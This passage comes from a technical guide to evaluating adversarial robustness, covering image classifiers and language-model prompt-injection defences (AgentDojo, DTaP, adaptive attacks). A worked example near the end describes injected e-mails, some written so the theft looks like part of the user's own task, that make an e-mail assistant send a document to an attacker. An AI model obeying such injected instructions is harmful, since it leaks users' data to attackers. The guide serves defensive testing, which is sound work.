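Developers have good reasons to keep using static tests. The SEP test requires six replies per example, or about 55,000 for all 9,160 examples. The Genetic attack may require 819,200 replies for only 1,024 examples, plus the computation for the attacking and judging models. A static test also gives every model the same inputs, so different groups can compare their results. Search attacks vary a lot from run to run, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. The SecPO team also had to rebuild their attack because the code wasn't public.

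In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues said that the automated attacks of the time made defences look more robust than they were. They still argued for standard benchmarks and public rankings, because they expected few outside groups to have the resources or incentive to break language-model defences one by one. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke defences this way. The cost has since fallen, and Chen and colleagues say their version of the attack can test all 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200.

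Static tests can also detect *regressions*, where a change to a model undoes something that used to work. If a fixed injection succeeds against a new version of a model but failed against the old one, the developer has found a real fault without running a search. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of check after compressing the defended Qwen model to run on a single graphics processor, and none of the fixed AgentDojo injections succeeded. But compression also reduced the undefended model's static ASR from 26.9% to 11.2%, so a static score can evidently change for reasons that have little to do with security.

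A developer who relies only on a static regression test can also reject a more robust model. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO on the stored injections instead of the simple ones, its static ASR rose from 2.9% to 5.5%, but the success rates of all three adaptive attacks fell, one of them from 94.0% to 6.5%.

A fixed list of attacks can be much more demanding than these templates. DTaP is a benchmark of agent tasks with strong injections written in advance. Its injections succeeded against Meta-SecAlign's version of Qwen in 45.9% of 1,838 cases, while the fixed injections in AgentDojo succeeded only 2.2% of the time against the same model. DTaP therefore exposed most of the weakness that the easier lists had missed, without adapting its attacks to the model. It will remain informative only as long as developers don't train on its injections or similar ones.

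## How to test a model so that the robustness claim holds

A low attack success rate is evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable model. Most of the guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 are about making sure of this. They compiled their checklist from mistakes in earlier evaluations, and they warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not. An evaluator therefore needs to know the reason for each item.

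### Fix the perturbation set first

The evaluator should write down the perturbation set before running any attack. Otherwise, the developer can explain away each successful attack by saying that such inputs were never meant to count. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify.

The description of the set of allowed inputs must be exact enough to decide whether any given input is in it. For example, some CIFAR-10 papers use ε = 8/255 and others use ε = 0.031, which is 7.9 levels on the 0–255 scale. If an attack changes a pixel by the full 0.031 and a program then saves the image in whole levels, the change rounds up to 8 levels and the image is no longer in the set.

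The threat model should also list anything the attacker isn't supposed to know. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out from the model's outputs. Fresh random numbers for every query meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the outputs fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

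### Keep the search inside the set

The evaluator must count an attack as successful only if the final input lies inside the set of allowed inputs. A separate program should check this on the input in the form the model would receive, because if the attack code has the boundary wrong, a check that uses the same code will miss the error. For text, people may have to judge whether the meaning has survived, and for malware, somebody has to run the file to check that it still works.

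An attack should enforce the constraints during its search, as PGD and TFAdjusted do. If the constraints are checked only afterwards, the attack can stop at a forbidden input without looking for an allowed one, as the earlier example with 1,000 inputs showed.

Another option is to search over permitted actions instead of inputs. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe this with a manipulation function,

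$$x' = h(x, \delta),$$

where h makes a permitted kind of change to x, and δ holds the settings that the attack can adjust. In an attack on a malware detector, h might add bytes to a part of the file that the program never uses, and δ might be the values of those bytes. Every δ then gives a working program, so the attack wastes no effort on files that would not run.

### Search until the results level off

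An attack that stops too early can make almost any model look robust. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a defence that combines several networks. Its developers had attacked it with ten steps of PGD. On 100 images, its robust accuracy was 48% with ten steps and 0% with 100 steps.

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack used too few steps. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but in some cases attackers have needed a million. The evaluator should increase restarts and queries in the same way. Attacks that see only the model's outputs can need more than 100,000 queries.

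Results can also level off because the attack is stuck. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. At every step size, this version tended to level off at a lower loss than their own attack reached.

Some simple checks can reveal a stuck attack. An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step, and a larger radius should raise the success rate. An attack with no limit on the changes should succeed on every image, since it could replace the image with one from another class, so any failure in this case means the attack is faulty.

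### Use different attacks and adapt them to the defence

Adding steps to an attack doesn't help if the model has learned to make that kind of search miss adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against testing only with the training attack, even if it is the strongest one known. Training has tuned the model against that attack, so another may now be stronger.

The added attacks should work differently from the first. Running PGD both with and without a random start adds little. A gradient-free attack is more useful. It uses less information than a gradient attack, so it should succeed less often, and if it breaks images that the gradient attack can't, the model's gradients are probably misleading. A *transfer attack* builds adversarial examples against a similar model and tries them on the defended one, so it doesn't need the defended model's gradients.

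The evaluator also needs an attack designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of 13 published defences, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

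1. Read the paper and the code, and guess which component makes existing attacks fail.
2. Choose a loss that covers the whole defence, with as few extra terms as possible.
3. Check that the loss is *consistent*, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack.
4. Maximise it with gradients, or with a gradient-free search if it is hard to differentiate.
5. Use what went wrong to revise the guess, and try again.

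Cross-entropy is not always consistent. In the earlier example with ten classes, even a perfect optimiser would have returned a failed attack.

Two standard techniques help when gradients are missing or noisy. *Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) runs the defence normally on the forward pass but replaces it with a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. *Expectation over transformation* averages the gradient over many random draws. Pintor and colleagues reproduced a test of a JPEG-compression defence in which the attack had targeted the network without the compression. They measured 74% robust accuracy, which fell to about 1% when they used BPDA to attack the complete defence.

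No single attack would have worked against all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the testing of defences. They also found that many defences combining a new technique with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training could not reliably find adversarial examples against the new technique, so the model did not learn to resist them.

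### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack takes time, so evaluators usually begin with a standard set. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, halves it when progress slows, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR) takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
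- FAB also takes 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
- The gradient-free Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random queries.

The DLR loss corrects a weakness of cross-entropy. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ the highest and third-highest scores. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is then −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the model's answer nor the DLR loss, but it raises the probability of the correct class from 87% to a value that the computer rounds to 1. The gradient of cross-entropy then becomes zero, and an attack that follows it stops changing the input.

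The table shows why AutoAttack needs several attacks. It gives the robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured for four CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of about 8/255. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its gradients almost useless.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
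| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Training that controls the decision boundary | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Training with a replacement for cross-entropy | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The gradient attacks give nearly the same results on the first network. On every other network, at least one attack misses a large share of the failures that another finds.

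Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Wong and colleagues' network scored 46.1% under PGD-50-10 and 43.2% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. It excludes models with mostly zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop inside the model, because fixed attacks work poorly on them. Each attack runs only on images that have survived the previous ones. A warning appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The k-winners-take-all network triggered this warning, and running Square Attack from 30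 random starts instead of one lowered its robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%.

AutoAttack is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 images per model. But it can overestimate robustness, even near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. The top CIFAR-10 network there has 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to this trained network, raises the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but APGD adapted to MeanSparse with BPDA reduces robust accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original network. On the CIFAR-100 list, MeanSparse raises the top network's AutoAttack score from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the adapted attack reduces robust accuracy to 42.25%, again below the original.

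### Testing the attack itself

An evaluator can also plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces such a test, called a *unit test* after the small checks that programmers run on parts of their software. For each test image, it works as follows.

1. Keep the defended network except for its last layer.
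2. Draw random points well inside the ball around the image and label them 0, along with the image itself. Draw others on the boundary of the ball and label them 1.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the two groups perfectly. Every boundary point is now an allowed input that changes the model's answer.
4. Run the original attack on this altered network and record whether it finds such an input.
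5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, to see how hard the test is.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Eleven of 13 published evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. In one of these, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. Its code had left some of the network's layers in training mode, which changed the model's behaviour during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

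The test wrongly passed the other two evaluations. One attacked the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the altered network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. A pass therefore rules out some weak attacks but does not show that the attack will find every real adversarial example.

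Pintor and colleagues' six indicators help to find out why an attack fails.

| Warning sign | Usual repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or unavailable | Use BPDA |
| Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more | Average over many random draws |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different input | Return the best input found |
| The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
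| The attack fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | Attack the complete defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss |

The PGD code in four widely used software libraries had the returned-input fault, returning the last point even if an earlier one had fooled the model. For seven defences, Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attack, repaired the faults that the indicators revealed, and attacked again. Robust accuracy, originally between 32% and 95%, fell to 9% or less in every case. The indicators raised no false alarms on two sound evaluations. They also worked for evaluations of Windows and Android malware detectors, but they apply only to gradient attacks and detect only known faults.

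AttackBench (Cinà et al., 2025) compares attacks by running each one on the same models with the same total number of forward and backward passes. It plots robust accuracy against radius for each attack, then draws a combined curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each radius. An attack's *optimality* is close to 100% if its own curve stays near the combined one.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 102 attacks on nine networks. APGD had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, so naming the algorithm in a report is not enough. Optimality is measured against a curve that combines the best results from all the attacks, so if they all miss the same weakness, the best attack will still score close to 100%. Attacks that rank highly on existing networks may also do poorly against a new defence.

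Some recent tools build such checks into the evaluation. *Auto-ART* (2026) checks for signs of gradient masking before the main attacks begin. It uses FOSC, the measure Wang and colleagues developed for training attacks, and compares white-box with black-box results.

### When a cheap attack is enough

Strong attacks take too much computation to run at every stage of development. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attacking 42 image networks took 2.15 hours of GPU time with 10-step PGD and 41.03 hours with 200 steps. A faster attack is acceptable if a later test will reveal its errors. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) used PGD on validation images to decide when to stop training, then tested the finished models with AutoAttack.

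A fast attack can also rule out models that aren't robust enough, because a valid adversarial example proves a failure no matter which attack found it. If a model has 20% robust accuracy under PGD-10 and the project requires 40%, no stronger test is needed. But a score of 50% under PGD-10 does not show that the model meets the requirement, because a stronger attack could lower the score below 40%.

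Comparing variants of a model under a weaker attack is risky because the attack may overstate some variants' robustness more than others'. In Croce and Hein's results, two CIFAR-10 networks scored 57.2% and 57.1% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 54.9% and 43.5% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran three of AutoAttack's four attacks on a quarter of the test images and got scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. A difference like this doesn't affect the comparison if it is similar for every model. To check that, an evaluator should run the stronger attack on a few variants of each type.

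Huang and colleagues saw even larger differences between ordinary networks when perturbations were confined to a small Euclidean ball. Of the images that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly, 60.1% survived 10-step PGD but only 8.4% survived 200 steps. The survival rate for DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only 2 points. Across all 42 networks, the survival rate at 10 steps had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with the drop from 10 to 200 steps.

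Another quantity from the same short attack, *drift*, did predict the later drop, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Drift is the extra fall in the margin that PGD achieves beyond a single step, divided by the largest fall that a straight-line approximation predicts. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points under the longer attack, including all 11 with the highest drift. Choosing 11 networks by survival rate would have identified only five of the 17.

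An evaluator with limited computing time could therefore use drift to decide which models to test first, but not to measure how robust they are. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives another reason for caution, because in small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the loss and gradients changed in similar ways during attacks on models with very different robust accuracy.

### Choosing a checkpoint

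Developers often save a model many times during training and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. If the attack stays inside the perturbation set, this score exceeds true robust accuracy by the model's obscurity to the attack, which is the share of images whose failures the attack misses. Choosing the highest score therefore favours checkpoints with high obscurity. Suppose one checkpoint has 44% true robust accuracy and the attack misses failures on another 4% of images, so it scores 48%. A later checkpoint with masked gradients has only 10% true robust accuracy, but the attack misses failures on 45% of images, so it scores 55% and the developer keeps it. Pan's collapsed network is an extreme case of this problem.

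Choosing the checkpoint with the best score adds a further bias, even with a strong attack, because some scores are high by chance. At a robust accuracy of about 45%, a score from 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points. If 100 checkpoints were equally robust and their sampling errors were independent, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because checkpoints tested on the same images tend to share sampling errors.

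Choosing the final checkpoint with a strong attack reduces the first bias. To avoid the second, the final figure should come from test images that were not used to choose the checkpoint. At least one of the final attacks should also be new, in case the checkpoint happens to resist the attacks used to select it.

### Rewriting a robustness claim

Suppose a developer trains an e-mail assistant to resist prompt injections and reports, "The model is robust; our training attack succeeds 2% of the time" (10 of 500 test tasks). The attack inserts one of a few fixed sentences into an e-mail. An evaluator could properly test this claim as follows.

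1. **Define the attacker.** The attacker writes one e-mail of up to 300 tokens but can't change the user's request. They know how the defence works, see the assistant's replies, and may make 800 attempts per task. An attack succeeds if the assistant sends a particular document to the attacker's address, which a program can check in the activity log.
2. **Build in the limits.** A language model writes and revises the e-mails. The program rejects any that are too long before they reach the assistant.
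3. **Try the attack on a vulnerable model.** The search succeeds on 97 of 100 tasks when the assistant has had no defensive training, so its failures against the trained assistant are informative.
4. **Use the whole budget.** Against the trained assistant, the success rate is 9% after 100 attempts, 17% after 400 and 18% after 800. This search probably has little left to find.
5. **Add a different attack.** People who have studied the defence write e-mails that present the theft as part of the user's own task. They work within the same limits. Together, the two attacks break 124 tasks.
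6. **Check the successes.** Four of them turn out to depend on a fault that showed the assistant two of the attacker's e-mails at once. The evaluator corrects the fault and repeats both attacks on those tasks without success. This leaves 120 broken tasks, or 24%.

The developer can now make a more precise claim:

> Attackers broke 120 of 500 test tasks (24%; 95% confidence interval 20% to 28%). They controlled one e-mail of up to 300 tokens, knew the defence and had 800 attempts per task for each attack. We used an automated search and attacks that people wrote for this defence. The search broke 97 of 100 tasks on the undefended assistant. We checked that every e-mail counted as a successful attack was within the limits. The interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for attacks we didn't try, so the true rate could be higher.

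The original 2% had a confidence interval of 1.1% to 3.6%, but this covered only uncertainty about how often the fixed sentences would work on similar tasks. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval without bringing it closer to 24%. The defence still helps, since it lowered the automated search's success rate from 97% to 18%.

### Can any set of attacks prove robustness?

Even a careful evaluation with attacks can't prove a model robust, because an attack that nobody tried might succeed. Where a verifier can certify the model, a certificate is better evidence, though it covers only the inputs checked.

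The rewritten claim covers only the results of particular attacks under stated limits, so a stronger attack discovered later would not make it false. Any conclusion about untried attacks is less certain, and its strength depends on how well the evaluators searched. Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, if an attack can't find planted examples, its failure to break a defence is no reason to believe the defence is robust, even if nobody has broken it yet.

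Independent attempts to break a defence strengthen the evidence for its robustness, so Carlini and colleagues urge developers to publish their code and trained models. They counted about one paper that re-tests defences for every ten that propose them. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested a group of defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

After Mądry and colleagues published their CIFAR-10 network, it became a standard target for new attacks. Its reported robust accuracy was 47.0%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 44.0%. By 2021, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, the two most successful attacks on it differed by only 0.03 points. A much stronger attack could still exist, but many researchers have looked for one.
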